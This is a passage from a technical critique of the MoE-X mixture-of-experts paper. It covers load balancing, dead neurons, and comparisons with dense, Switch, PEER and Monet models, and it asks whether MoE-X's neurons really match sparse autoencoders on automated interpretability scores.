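The disagreement may arise because a penalty can shrink GELU activations but not make them exactly zero. Yang and colleagues don't say which activation function they used with their penalty. It would be useful to add an ordinary mixture with ReLU experts and a mild penalty to the ablation, because it could match MoE-X's 166 active neurons without tying routing to sparsity.

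### The load-balancing loss

A mixture trained on prediction alone tends to use only a few of its experts. The experts that improve early get chosen more often and so improve further, while the rest get few tokens to learn from. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (Omi, Sen and Farhadi, 2025) reports this in language models with 32 experts per layer trained without any balancing.

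The usual countermeasure, which Yang and colleagues also use, is to add a second loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \lambda M \sum_{j=1}^{M} F_j P_j$$

$F_j$ is the share of tokens in the batch for which expert $j$ has the highest score. $P_j$ is the average probability the router assigns to expert $j$ over the batch. With eight experts in perfect balance, every $F_j$ and $P_j$ is 1/8, the sum is 1/8, and the loss equals $\lambda$, or 0.001. If an ordinary router sends every token to one expert with near certainty, the loss approaches $8\lambda$.

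$F_j$ is a count and has no useful gradient, so training acts on the probabilities, lowering those of busy experts and raising those of idle ones. An ordinary router can do this by changing its own weights. In MoE-X, an expert's score depends only on its encoder, so the loss can lower a busy expert's score only by changing the encoder in a way that raises the router's estimate of how many neurons will be active. This pushes busy experts to become denser and idle ones to become sparser. The loss can also conflict more directly with routing to the sparsest expert. If one expert is the sparsest for most tokens, an even distribution requires sending many of them to experts with more active neurons.

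The best balancing weight has to be found by experiment. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that a larger weight makes routing more uniform but can harm prediction when it conflicts with specialisation. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, show the trade-off on an artificial task in which a network with 16 experts per layer had to reconstruct inputs drawn from 16 clusters of features. Without balancing, the choice of experts carried almost no information about the cluster (0.01 nats, where 2.77 would identify it completely). A weight of 0.0001 raised this to 1.56 nats, but a weight of 0.05 lowered it again to 0.31. The network reconstructed 97.4% of inputs perfectly with the lighter weight and 94.7% with the heavier one. These values don't transfer directly to MoE-X, whose router works differently, but they suggest trying weights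 well below and above 0.001, the only one Yang and colleagues report.

Another method balances the experts without a loss by adding a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts. After each step, it slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. This would suit MoE-X because it does not change the encoder weights, so popular experts would not have to become denser. However, it would still send some tokens to experts that are not the sparsest. In Mankash and colleagues' language models, versions with such a bias made slightly worse predictions than the best version without one.

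### Signs of failure

The value of the balance loss is a poor indicator of unbalanced routing. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that balanced routing does not minimise this loss. For example, if one of two experts has a probability of 0.51 on 60% of the tokens and 0.01 on the others, it wins 60% of the tokens with an average probability of only 0.31. The loss is then 0.92$\lambda$, below the $\lambda$ of an even split.

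In MoE-X the loss value is even less informative, because the scores are so close together. If one expert scores 0.95 on every token and the other seven score 0.85, the first expert is the top choice for every token. Yet its probability, computed over all eight scores, is only 0.14, and the loss rises from 0.00100 to 0.00109.

It is better to count all the tokens each expert processes, including those for which it is the second choice. If $u_j$ is expert $j$'s share of all assignments, the effective number of experts is $\exp(-\sum_j u_j \ln u_j)$. This is 8 when MoE-X uses all its experts equally and 2 when the same pair processes every token.

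Mankash and colleagues tracked this number in language models with 512 experts per layer, of which 26 ran for each token. One version had a penalty on large router scores but no balance loss, and the effective number of experts in the layer they monitored fell to 28. The busiest expert had 19.69 times its fair share, the maximum possible (512/26), which means the router chose it for every token. The layer had nearly become a dense layer with a fixed set of neurons. The model's prediction loss was 4.163, close to the 4.152 of a dense model with equal computation, so they could not have detected the failure from the loss curve alone.

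Experts can also be redundant even when they are used often. Omi and colleagues argue that forcing uniform use causes this by sending similar tokens to different experts, which then learn the same things. They measure redundancy by running all experts on the same tokens and averaging the cosine similarity between their outputs. This check is especially convenient for an upcycled model, because the similarity is 1 while the experts are exact copies and should fall as they specialise.

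Dead neurons are a risk with any ReLU layer. If a neuron's input is negative for every token, the neuron always outputs zero and gets no gradient through its output. The average number of active neurons doesn't show whether this is happening, since 166 per token could be drawn widely from the 16,384 neurons or from the same few hundred. The router may increase the risk because it favours inactive experts.

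Cetin and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it stays at zero for a whole training step of about a million tokens. With the penalty that left 29 neurons active, over 30% of neurons were dead, most of them after only about 1,000 steps. The chess model's steps are ten times smaller and each expert sees a quarter of the tokens, so a comparable check would span about 40 steps. The best remedy they tried was replacing a tenth of each dead neuron's input weights with random noise after every step. This almost eliminated dead neurons and left the prediction loss unchanged.

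The choice of optimizer may matter too. *Aurora* (2026) reports many dead neurons in the early layers of Rnj-1, an open model trained with the newer optimizer Muon, and suggests that other models trained with Muon may have the same problem. Yang and colleagues used AdamW, so their results may not hold for a model trained with a different optimizer.

Near-equal gates are normal in MoE-X because of the score formula, but in an ordinary mixture they would be a warning, since they can mean that the router has not learned to tell experts apart. The gap between the second and third highest scores is more useful. If it is tiny for most tokens, a neuron's activity will depend on near-ties in the router as much as on the text. Regularly comparing the estimated and actual numbers of active neurons would show whether the assumptions behind the router's scores still hold.

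## Comparing the model with dense and other mixture-of-experts models

Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with eight other designs on chess. They trained every model themselves, with eight layers each and the same reported settings. The dense models have 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, while the ordinary mixture-of-experts model and MoE-X each run two experts of 2,048 neurons, so about 42 million weights are active per token in both cases.

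| Model | Kind | Validation loss | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU (GPT-2 style) | Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | Dense | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| GEGLU | Dense | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| SoLU | Dense | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet-HD | Mixture | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet-VD | Mixture | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER | Mixture | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
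| Switch | Mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | Mixture | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Validation loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next character. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this loss, so losses ranging from 0.209 to 0.216 differ by at most 0.7% in perplexity. MoE-X stores 3.4 times as many weights as the GELU model but predicts only marginally better. Hardly any design change affects prediction on chess at this scale, so chess is an easy test of whether a readable design harms prediction.

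The model in the Switch row is an ordinary mixture of experts with GELU experts and a learned router. It runs two experts per token, whereas the original Switch Transformer runs one. Although it was not built to be interpretable, its coverage is 0.424, close to the 0.428 of MoE-X. It gains 0.068 over the dense GELU model, while MoE-X gains 0.072. MoE-X has a clear lead only in board reconstruction, and part of that lead may come from upcycling.

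The dense ReLU model scores below its GELU counterpart on both measures, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that sparsity helps. ReLU may help only in combination with other parts of the design. The gap may also be due to variation between training runs, in which case the 0.004 difference between Switch and MoE-X is not evidence that either is better.

Other researchers have proposed the activation functions GEGLU and SoLU (softmax linear unit) to improve interpretability. A GEGLU neuron multiplies a GELU activation by a second projection of the input. Both functions score below plain GELU, and Yang and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of improved interpretability need thorough re-evaluation.

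Some of GEGLU's deficit may come from the scoring method. The second projection can be negative, so a GEGLU neuron can have a large negative activation, which the detectors treat as "off". A neuron that signalled a white knight on f3 with large negative values would get no credit. Scoring each neuron twice, once with its sign reversed, would show how much this matters.

Yang and colleagues also varied model size, giving the dense models 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 neurons per layer and running one, two or four experts in the mixtures. They report that MoE-X consistently scored best for a given number of active parameters, especially in reconstruction. The dense models grow by adding neurons, whereas the mixtures always have 16,384 per layer and grow by using more of them at a time. The smallest mixture therefore has eight times as many neurons per layer as the smallest dense model.

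### Monet and PEER

PEER and Monet use far more and far smaller experts than MoE-X. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) introduced PEER to save computation and made no claim about interpretability. Each PEER expert is a single neuron with its own encoder row and decoder column. The main version has 1,048,576 experts, and eight routing heads each choose 16 per token.

Comparing a token with a million experts one by one would be too slow, so PEER uses product keys. It arranges the experts in a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and gives each row and each column a learned vector. The router turns the token into a query, compares one half of it with the row vectors and the other half with the column vectors, and adds the results:

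$$s_{ij} = a_i + b_j$$

The best 16 experts must lie in the 16 best rows and the 16 best columns, so the router can find them by ranking only 256 candidates instead of searching the full grid.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, also use a grid, but their aim is to make the experts monosemantic. In the horizontal version, Monet-HD, they cut each expert into an encoder half and a decoder half. A layer stores 512 of each and can combine any encoder half with any decoder half, which gives 262,144 experts:

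$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

The router picks encoder halves and decoder halves separately, and an expert's gate is the product of its two halves' gates. The vertical version, Monet-VD, instead builds each expert from a left half and a right half, which each supply half of the hidden neurons and half of the outputs. In both versions, the number of stored weights grows with the square root of the number of experts.

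Yang and colleagues suggest that product keys explain the low scores, because experts that share keys cannot function independently. The formula for $s_{ij}$ shows this dependence. Suppose that the expert in row 1, column 1 and the expert in row 2, column 2 both score 10. The scores of the other two experts in those rows and columns must then add up to 20, so at least one of them also scores 10 or more, whether or not it is relevant to the token. Monet's constraint is stricter, because if one head picks two encoder halves and two decoder halves, all four combinations run.

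This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it. Both designs have several routing heads, which weakens the constraint because one head can select the first expert while another selects the second. A direct test would compare shared keys with independent ones in otherwise identical models. The smallest PEER layer that He tried has 16,384 experts, which is few enough to give each its own key.

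Other explanations are possible. With 128 of about a million experts active, each of PEER's single-neuron experts processes about 1 in 8,192 tokens, while an expert in MoE-X processes 1 in 4. Yang and colleagues justified upcycling MoE-X by arguing that its experts would otherwise get too little training, which is a much greater concern for PEER. They also don't report how many experts their PEER and Monet models have. To match the dense models' active parameters, PEER would have to retrieve around 4,000 neurons per token, far more than the 128 in its main published version.

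"Active parameters" is an unclear term for Monet because its standard implementation runs all the halves on every token and then multiplies most of the results by zero. If Yang and colleagues counted all of those weights as active, their Monet models had about 42 million weights in total, compared with 143 million for MoE-X. If they counted only the chosen halves, the Monet models could have been much larger.

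Monet-HD is also less wide than its number of experts suggests. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each of the 512 encoder halves has 16 neurons, for a total of 8,192, as many as an ordinary dense layer in a model of that size. Written out as a wide code, the layer would have about 4.2 million entries, but these are 512 copies of each neuron. The copies of a neuron share one encoder row and differ only in the gate of the decoder half, which lets them respond to different combinations of neuron and routing choice.

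#### What Monet's developers measured

Park and colleagues interpret the routing scores of whole experts, whereas the chess comparison scores hidden neurons multiplied by their gates. Park and colleagues show experts that respond to U.S. states, to chemical compounds and to cartilage. Two other experts respond to the letters "Bay", one in place names such as "Bay Area" and one in "Bayesian". These are selected examples, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantitatively evaluate their automatic descriptions.

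Their quantitative evidence comes from removing experts. In a version trained on code, they assigned an expert to a programming language if its routing probability for that language was at least twice as high as for any other. They then deleted each language's experts and measured pass@100, the share of programming problems the model solves at least once in 100 attempts. Deleting the Python experts lowered the Python score by 30.6 percentage points and the scores in five other languages by 1.1 points on average. Deleting the experts for any of those five languages lowered that language's score by 9.1 to 26.6 points and the remaining scores by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average.

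This is good evidence that Monet keeps different kinds of knowledge in different experts. It is weaker evidence about single experts, because each deletion removed tens of thousands of them (57,162 for Python). An expert that handles both Python loops and Python file names would pass this test without being monosemantic. Monet's low chess scores therefore don't contradict these results, which concern large groups of experts and broader topics. Scoring Monet's routing gates as detectors of chess pieces would make the two kinds of evidence easier to compare.

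Monet performed slightly worse than dense models with similar total parameters. After training on 100 billion tokens, the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet-VD averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks without examples in the prompt, and Monet-HD averaged 46.3%. A 1.3-billion-parameter Llama-style dense model averaged 48.4%. Monet also needed about 8% more computation to process the same text.

### Language models

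For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues trained models in two sizes on a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The small models have 12 layers and token vectors of 768 entries, and the medium ones have 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Each of the 100,000 training steps used 320 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 32.8 billion tokens, or a little over three passes through the sample. Yang and colleagues also trained the GPT-2 models in this comparison on the same data, rather than using the ones OpenAI released.

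The comparison uses perplexity on four sets of text. The total parameter counts below are estimates that assume each mixture has seven extra copies of every MLP layer.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 124M | 22.83 | 32.71 | 49.89 | 44.36 |
| Switch Small | 180M | 520M | 18.36 | 27.63 | 45.22 | 38.90 |
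| MoE-X Small | 180M | 520M | 19.42 | 28.11 | 43.80 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354M | 354M | 17.19 | 24.31 | 37.87 | 35.70 |
| Switch Medium | 555M | 1,760M | 15.43 | 20.82 | 35.41 | 34.71 |
| MoE-X Medium | 555M | 1,760M | 14.78 | 21.34 | 35.01 | 35.16 |

As Yang and colleagues' abstract claims, MoE-X has lower perplexity than GPT-2, and this is true at both sizes on all four datasets. But MoE-X Small activates 45% more parameters per token than GPT-2 Small, and MoE-X Medium activates 57% more than GPT-2 Medium, whereas the models compared on chess have equal active parameters.

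The two GPT-2 models allow a rough estimate of how a dense model with 180 million parameters would perform. If log perplexity falls linearly with log model size, its perplexity would be about 20.6 on OpenWebText, 29.4 on LAMBADA, 45.2 on WikiText-103 and 41.1 on WikiText-2. MoE-X Small would still do better on the first three, but by 3 to 6% instead of 12 to 15%, and would do worse on WikiText-2. The line is fitted to only two models, but the estimate suggests that a good part of the reported advantage comes from using more parameters per token.

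A dense model with the same total number of parameters would probably outperform MoE-X. GPT-2 Medium has fewer parameters than MoE-X Small (354 million against about 520 million) and a lower perplexity on every dataset. But it uses about twice as much computation per token, and mixture-of-experts models are meant to avoid that extra computation.

The comparison with Switch is much fairer because both models have the same number and size of experts. Switch Small beats MoE-X Small on three of the four datasets, and the medium models win on two each. On OpenWebText, MoE-X's perplexity is 6% higher than Switch's at the small size and 4% lower at the medium size. These results show no sign that ReLU experts and sparsity routing together seriously harm prediction. Yang and colleagues describe Switch as slightly ahead but comparable.

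The four columns are also not independent tests, because the standard test sets of WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 contain the same articles and differ in which rare words they replace with a placeholder. If Yang and colleagues used those test sets, MoE-X Small beats Switch Small by 1.4 points on one version and loses by 3.7 on the other. Differences of that size may then reflect how a model handles the placeholder more than how well it predicts English.

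### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Active parameters are a good measure of computation per token, but a mixture can have more total parameters than a dense model with the same number of active ones. In He's experiments with PEER, increasing the number of stored experts from 16,384 to 1,048,576 lowered perplexity from 23.47 to 20.64, with 128 experts active in every case. When a mixture beats a dense model with equal active parameters, it may do so just because it has more weights in which to store information.

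It helps to report both computation per token and stored parameters, as Mankash and colleagues do. Their dense model performs 133 million multiplications per token and stores 104 million parameters, while their ordinary mixture performs 138 million and stores 364 million. When both models are mixtures, a comparison can match both quantities. *MoRE* (2026), which proposes a cheaper kind of router, includes a comparison with a PEER model of 150,544 experts. With that many experts, the two models match in the parameters stored in their experts. The size of the router's queries and the number of active experts then make the computation per token match, including the router's share.

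A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so a mixture can't match it in both total parameters and parameters used per token. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Lo et al., 2026) instead compares models with equal total parameters and equal total training computation. A mixture needs less computation per token, so it can train on more tokens with the same total. For models with 2 billion parameters, the computation needed to train the dense model on 65 billion tokens was enough to train the sparsest mixture on up to 541 billion. Mixtures that used about 20% of their parameters per token beat the dense model, and the same share worked best with 7 billion parameters. The mixtures did only slightly worse when they repeated a limited set of data so that they needed no more unique text than the dense model.

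For their language comparison, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium, the dense model, and MoE-X Small on the same number of tokens, so GPT-2 Medium used about twice as much computation. Under Li and colleagues' rule, MoE-X Small would train for about twice as long, which could narrow or close the gap. Li and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size for each model, since even a change in the number of experts can shift the best values. The chess models all used the same learning rate, which may have suited some designs better than others.

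A fair comparison of interpretability would also score the same number of neurons in each model, since coverage favours layers with more candidates. The dense chess models have 4,096 neurons and Switch and MoE-X have 16,384, though the effective number of candidates in the mixtures may be smaller. If each expert received a random quarter of the scored positions, its neurons would be inactive on the rest, so none could have a recall above 0.25 or an F1 score above 0.4. Switch and MoE-X both have average F1 scores above 0.4, so their routing at the scored positions must either depend on the board or send more positions to some experts than to others.

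The second possibility is quite likely if Yang and colleagues read activations only at the full stops after move numbers, as Karvonen and colleagues did. A router could send nearly all of these identical full stops to the same two experts and still be balanced over the whole text. The scores would then depend on about 4,096 neurons, as in the dense models, so the mixtures' extra width could not explain their lead. Counting how many scored positions each expert processes would show whether this happens.

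A dense chess model with 16,384 neurons per layer would be an especially informative baseline, but it is missing from the comparison. It would have as many neurons as MoE-X and almost the same total parameters, about 143 million, but would use 3.4 times the computation per token. If MoE-X matched its scores, the mixture would provide the benefits of a wide layer with less computation. If the dense model scored much higher, as the width study suggests it might, routing would be saving computation but losing some interpretability.

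## Checking the claim to match sparse autoencoders

The abstract in the ICML proceedings keeps the preprint's claim that MoE-X surpasses SAEs in interpretability. Yang and colleagues support this with chess scores, automatically written descriptions of neurons in their language models, and the prediction errors that SAEs cause. In the body of the paper, they write more cautiously that the small language model matches the SAE and only the medium one surpasses it.

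### An SAE on the chess model

The MoE-X paper's chess baseline is an SAE with 4,096 features, trained on the residual stream (the vector that passes from one block to the next) of a dense model with 2,048 neurons per layer. The SAE has a coverage of 0.45, slightly higher than the 0.428 of the MoE-X model in the paper's main comparison. MoE-X's strength is board reconstruction, but the paper doesn't state the SAE's value for that measure.

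The claim that MoE-X beats the SAE on chess with the same total parameters comes from a plot of models of several sizes. An SAE with 4,096 features on 512-entry vectors has 4.2 million weights. The dense model has about 25 million, which makes 29 million with one SAE, or 59 million with a separate SAE for each of the eight layers. MoE-X stores about 143 million whether it runs one, two or four experts per token. The sizes can match only if the count for MoE-X leaves out the experts that don't run. In that case, the version that overtakes the SAE in coverage is presumably the one with four active experts, which uses about 75 million weights per token.

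Karvonen and colleagues provide another point of comparison, the best published SAEs for a chess model.

| Units scored | Number of units | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE of Yang and colleagues | 4,096 | 0.45 | not stated |
| Best SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues | 4,096 or 8,192 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Neurons of the main MoE-X model | 16,384 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Neurons of the widest dense model | 8,192 | 0.53 | not stated |

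MoE-X comes close to the best SAEs on both scores. But 0.48 and 0.85 are the best results from over 500 SAEs, and they may belong to two different ones. The underlying model also differs, and the two groups may have treated pieces on their starting squares differently. The numbers are compatible with MoE-X being about as good as an SAE on chess, but they don't show that it is better. They do suggest that the baseline of 0.45 was reasonable. An ordinary dense layer has the highest coverage in the table, so a mixture of experts isn't necessary to beat an SAE on coverage.

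The units don't match either. An SAE on the residual stream gets credit for facts from earlier layers that the sixth MLP layer doesn't use, while MoE-X benefits from having four times as many candidate detectors as the baseline. Nobody has measured either effect, so we have no reason to assume they cancel out.

### Detection scoring on ordinary text

For the language models, Yang and colleagues used detection scoring, a method that Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2024. It tests whether a written description of a neuron is good enough to predict which texts activate it. The procedure has four steps:

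1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record the activations in one layer.
2. Choose 1,000 neurons at random. For each one, show 20 activating passages of 32 tokens to an explainer, the language model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which writes a short description.
3. Give the description to a scorer, here the same language model, along with 100 passages that activate the neuron and 100 that don't. The scorer sees five passages at a time and judges each one separately.
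4. Calculate the share of correct judgments. Guessing gives 50%.

The activating passages include ten from each tenth of the neuron's activation distribution, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. This is a strength of the design, because a description that fits a unit's strongest activations often fits the rest less well. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on SAEs, reported significantly lower scores on randomly chosen text than on a mix that included the strongest activations, though the SAE features still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers.

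MoE-X Small matched an SAE on GPT-2 Small, and MoE-X Medium did better. Yang and colleagues plot these results as accuracy for each tenth of the activation range, with 95% confidence intervals, but don't state average scores.

Among the results on text, only the medium model's supports the word "surpassing", and it compares models of very different sizes. MoE-X Medium uses 555 million parameters per token, and GPT-2 Small has 124 million. But the researchers scored MoE-X Medium and the SAE at the same relative depth, layer 16 of 24 and layer 8 of 12. An SAE on GPT-2 Medium would have been the natural comparison, since they had already trained that model.

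Size alone may explain part of the lead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran similar tests on SAEs for Pythia, a family of open language models. Scores rose with model size even when the models had random weights. They suspect this is because their SAEs grew with the models, and a larger SAE can have more specific features, which are easier to recognise.

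If so, the size of the SAE matters too. Yang and colleagues mention only one size, 4,096 features. On GPT-2 Small's 768-entry vectors, that would be about five features per dimension, whereas Heap and colleagues mostly used 64. MoE-X Small has 24,576 neurons in the layer compared with the SAE. A larger SAE might have been harder to match.

#### What the accuracy leaves out

Half of the test passages activate the neuron, a much larger share than in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron responds to 1% of ordinary passages, and the scorer correctly accepts 80% of these but also wrongly accepts 5% of the others. The detection score is 87.5%. But out of 10,000 ordinary passages, the scorer would accept 80 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 495 that don't, so only about one in seven of the accepted passages would activate it.

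Random passages are also easy to reject. Suppose a neuron responds only to "evening" and the explainer describes it as a detector of times of day. That description is too broad, but few of the 100 other passages will mention a time of day, so the mistake barely lowers the score. The test would need passages with "morning" and "afternoon" to catch it.

Every scored neuron also needs at least 100 activating passages. Neurons that never or rarely fire can't be scored, so a layer could have a high average score even if many of its neurons are dead. GELU neurons, by contrast, are almost never at zero, so someone has to choose a cut-off below which they count as inactive. Yang and colleagues don't mention a cut-off. The choice affects any comparison with the neurons of GPT-2 or Switch, but not the one between MoE-X and the SAE.

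### Faithfulness

When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity on OpenWebText rose from 22.83 to 31.60, an increase of 38%. The increase was 17% on LAMBADA and 11% on both WikiText sets. If log perplexity again falls linearly with log model size, a dense model with a perplexity of 31.60 would have about 37 million parameters, less than a third of GPT-2 Small's.

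In their chess experiments they describe the damage as loss recovery, and put it at about 96% for the SAE and 100% for MoE-X. Karvonen and colleagues define this measure as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H_*$ its loss with the rebuilt activations, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activations.

Replacing activations with zeros does so much harm that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. GPT-2 Small's loss on OpenWebText is $\ln 22.83 = 3.13$ without the SAE and $\ln 31.60 = 3.45$ with it. If zeroing left the model guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, its loss would be 10.82, and the SAE would recover 95.8% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing. An SAE can therefore recover 96% of that increase and still raise perplexity by 38%.

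Any model's neurons reproduce its output exactly, without a reconstruction step, so MoE-X's perfect fidelity isn't evidence that its neurons are readable. GPT-2's polysemantic neurons have the same fidelity, as do the neurons of a network with random weights. The dense GELU model in the chess comparison also has 100% loss recovery by this standard, with a coverage of 0.356. Once a model's neurons are readable, perfect fidelity is a good reason to prefer them to SAE features.

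Using an SAE also doesn't require accepting worse predictions. An analyst can write the activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, $a = \hat{a} + e$, and keep $e$ as an unexplained term, so the model behaves exactly as before. The rise in perplexity when $e$ is dropped measures how much of the model's behaviour the features fail to capture.

MoE-X also leaves part of its computation unexplained, because the model will depend on some neurons whose descriptions predict their activity poorly. A fair comparison would set to zero every SAE feature or MoE-X neuron with a detection score below, say, 80%, and measure the resulting perplexity. For the SAE, this would capture both the reconstruction error and the loss from removing poorly described features. For MoE-X, it would show how well the model performs with only its well-described neurons.

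The wide code also accounts only for an MLP layer, so someone studying MoE-X would still need a separate way to interpret attention. An SAE on the residual stream covers the results of attention as well as those of the MLP layers.

### How much it means to match an SAE

Researchers have questioned both SAEs and the automated scores that make their features look interpretable. If an untrained network can get a similar score, matching an SAE on that score is a weak achievement.

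#### Random transformers

Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model, on the same model before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some of the copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so a token never had the same vector twice.

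They scored 100 features from each SAE, using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. Their main measure was fuzzing, in which the scorer gets passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. They also used detection. The setup closely matches the one for MoE-X, using the same language model and the same collection of web text.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The scores differed more in small models, such as the 70-million-parameter one, where random weights did relatively badly. GPT-2 Small and MoE-X Small are closer in size to these small models, so the overlap may be smaller for them.

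A random network can have describable features because the same token always enters it as the same vector, and random layers preserve much of that structure. An SAE can then find a feature for a single word. One such feature in a random 6.9-billion-parameter model had its strongest activations on "Stark", in passages about Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. (The explainer described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, which also shows how unreliable a description can be.)

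To separate such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, and some features that responded to many different tokens still had accurate descriptions. In the random models, the spread stayed low, and features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions.

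The scores were also a poor measure of SAE quality. On the one-billion-parameter model, a very small SAE with only four active features reconstructed activations much worse than the standard one, yet its features scored about as well. Scores did fall sharply in the later layers for an SAE trained on only a million tokens. Still, matching one SAE's detection score doesn't show that the SAE was a strong baseline.

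The MoE-X neurons listed by Yang and colleagues fit this concern to some extent. Their table shows 15 neurons from the small model, which respond to features such as currency symbols before numbers, ellipses, hashtags, repeated punctuation marks and contractions with apostrophes. Nearly all respond to the form of the text, and the clearest exception is the neuron for times of day. A currency symbol or an ellipsis can be a single token, which a random network could also detect. Ordinal numbers and words in capitals cover many different tokens, so a random network would be less likely to group them. Measuring how widely each neuron's activations spread across tokens, for all 1,000 scored neurons, would show whether they typically respond to single tokens or to groups of different ones.

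#### Partly random SAEs

In the experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. Most of their experiments used the twelfth layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. A third version fixed the encoder and trained only the thresholds and the decoder.

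Features from the version with limited movement had an average detection accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE of the same type. On a causal editing test, which swaps feature values to change one fact about a subject without changing others, this version did as well as the normal SAE.

These near-ties are less damaging than they first appear, because the features in this version may still have learned a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a new target, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

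The versions with fully frozen parts did clearly worse. With frozen decoders, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. They explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had a detection accuracy above 0.7.

That last version is the most relevant to MoE-X, because a ReLU neuron with a random encoder row is almost the same as an untrained MLP neuron. It suggests that a wide layer of untrained neurons would contain a fair number of describable ones, but its average score would be well below a good SAE's. MoE-X Small's match with the SAE would then be hard to attribute to the scoring alone.

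Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and made some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, recovered 43%. The features the SAEs recovered were almost always frequent ones. A detection score can't reveal such gaps, because it measures whether each unit in a sample has a clear meaning, not whether the units together cover what the model represents.

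SAEs have also been disappointing in practice. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), as part of the evidence that SAE features generalize poorly across tasks. If SAE features are of limited help in detecting a concept in new data, neurons that are equally easy to describe may be too.

#### In defence of the yardstick

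Neither group concludes that SAEs don't work. Heap and colleagues say that average scores can't establish that SAEs find what trained models have learned, but that their results don't show that SAEs miss it. Korznikov and colleagues call their paper a critique of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

On chess, SAEs on a model with random weights scored far below SAEs on a trained one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is easier for a random network because concepts in language are rare and often tied to particular words. The text of a chess game has no word for most facts about the board, so a model has to compute them. That MoE-X came close to the SAE on chess is therefore better evidence than that it matched the SAE on text, even though the chess numbers look less favourable.

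Automated scores can also distinguish between the neurons of some networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test on 100 random neurons from each of several models, in which guessing would score 0.5. An ordinary dense model scored 0.565, a dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667, and the sparse model scored 0.866. So width made little difference without sparsity. These scores come from different models and a smaller set of test passages, so they aren't directly comparable with the SAE scores above, but differences this large show that the measure has some use.

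### Controls for a convincing comparison

The easiest missing control to run is a random version of MoE-X. One could take a trained model and replace the encoder weights in the scored layer with random numbers that have the same column means and variances. The router uses only those statistics, so it would send tokens to almost the same experts as before, and its estimate of the number of active neurons would not change. The individual neurons, however, would lose everything they had learned. If they still scored nearly as well as the trained neurons, the scores would mostly reflect routing and sparsity. This control requires no training and works for coverage and reconstruction as well as detection. On text, scoring neurons with one another's descriptions would also help check the scorer.

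The closest post-hoc rival to MoE-X is a transcoder and not an SAE on the residual stream. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP layer, taking the same input $x$ and approximating the output $y$:

$$\hat{y} = V\,\text{ReLU}(Ux + b) + c$$

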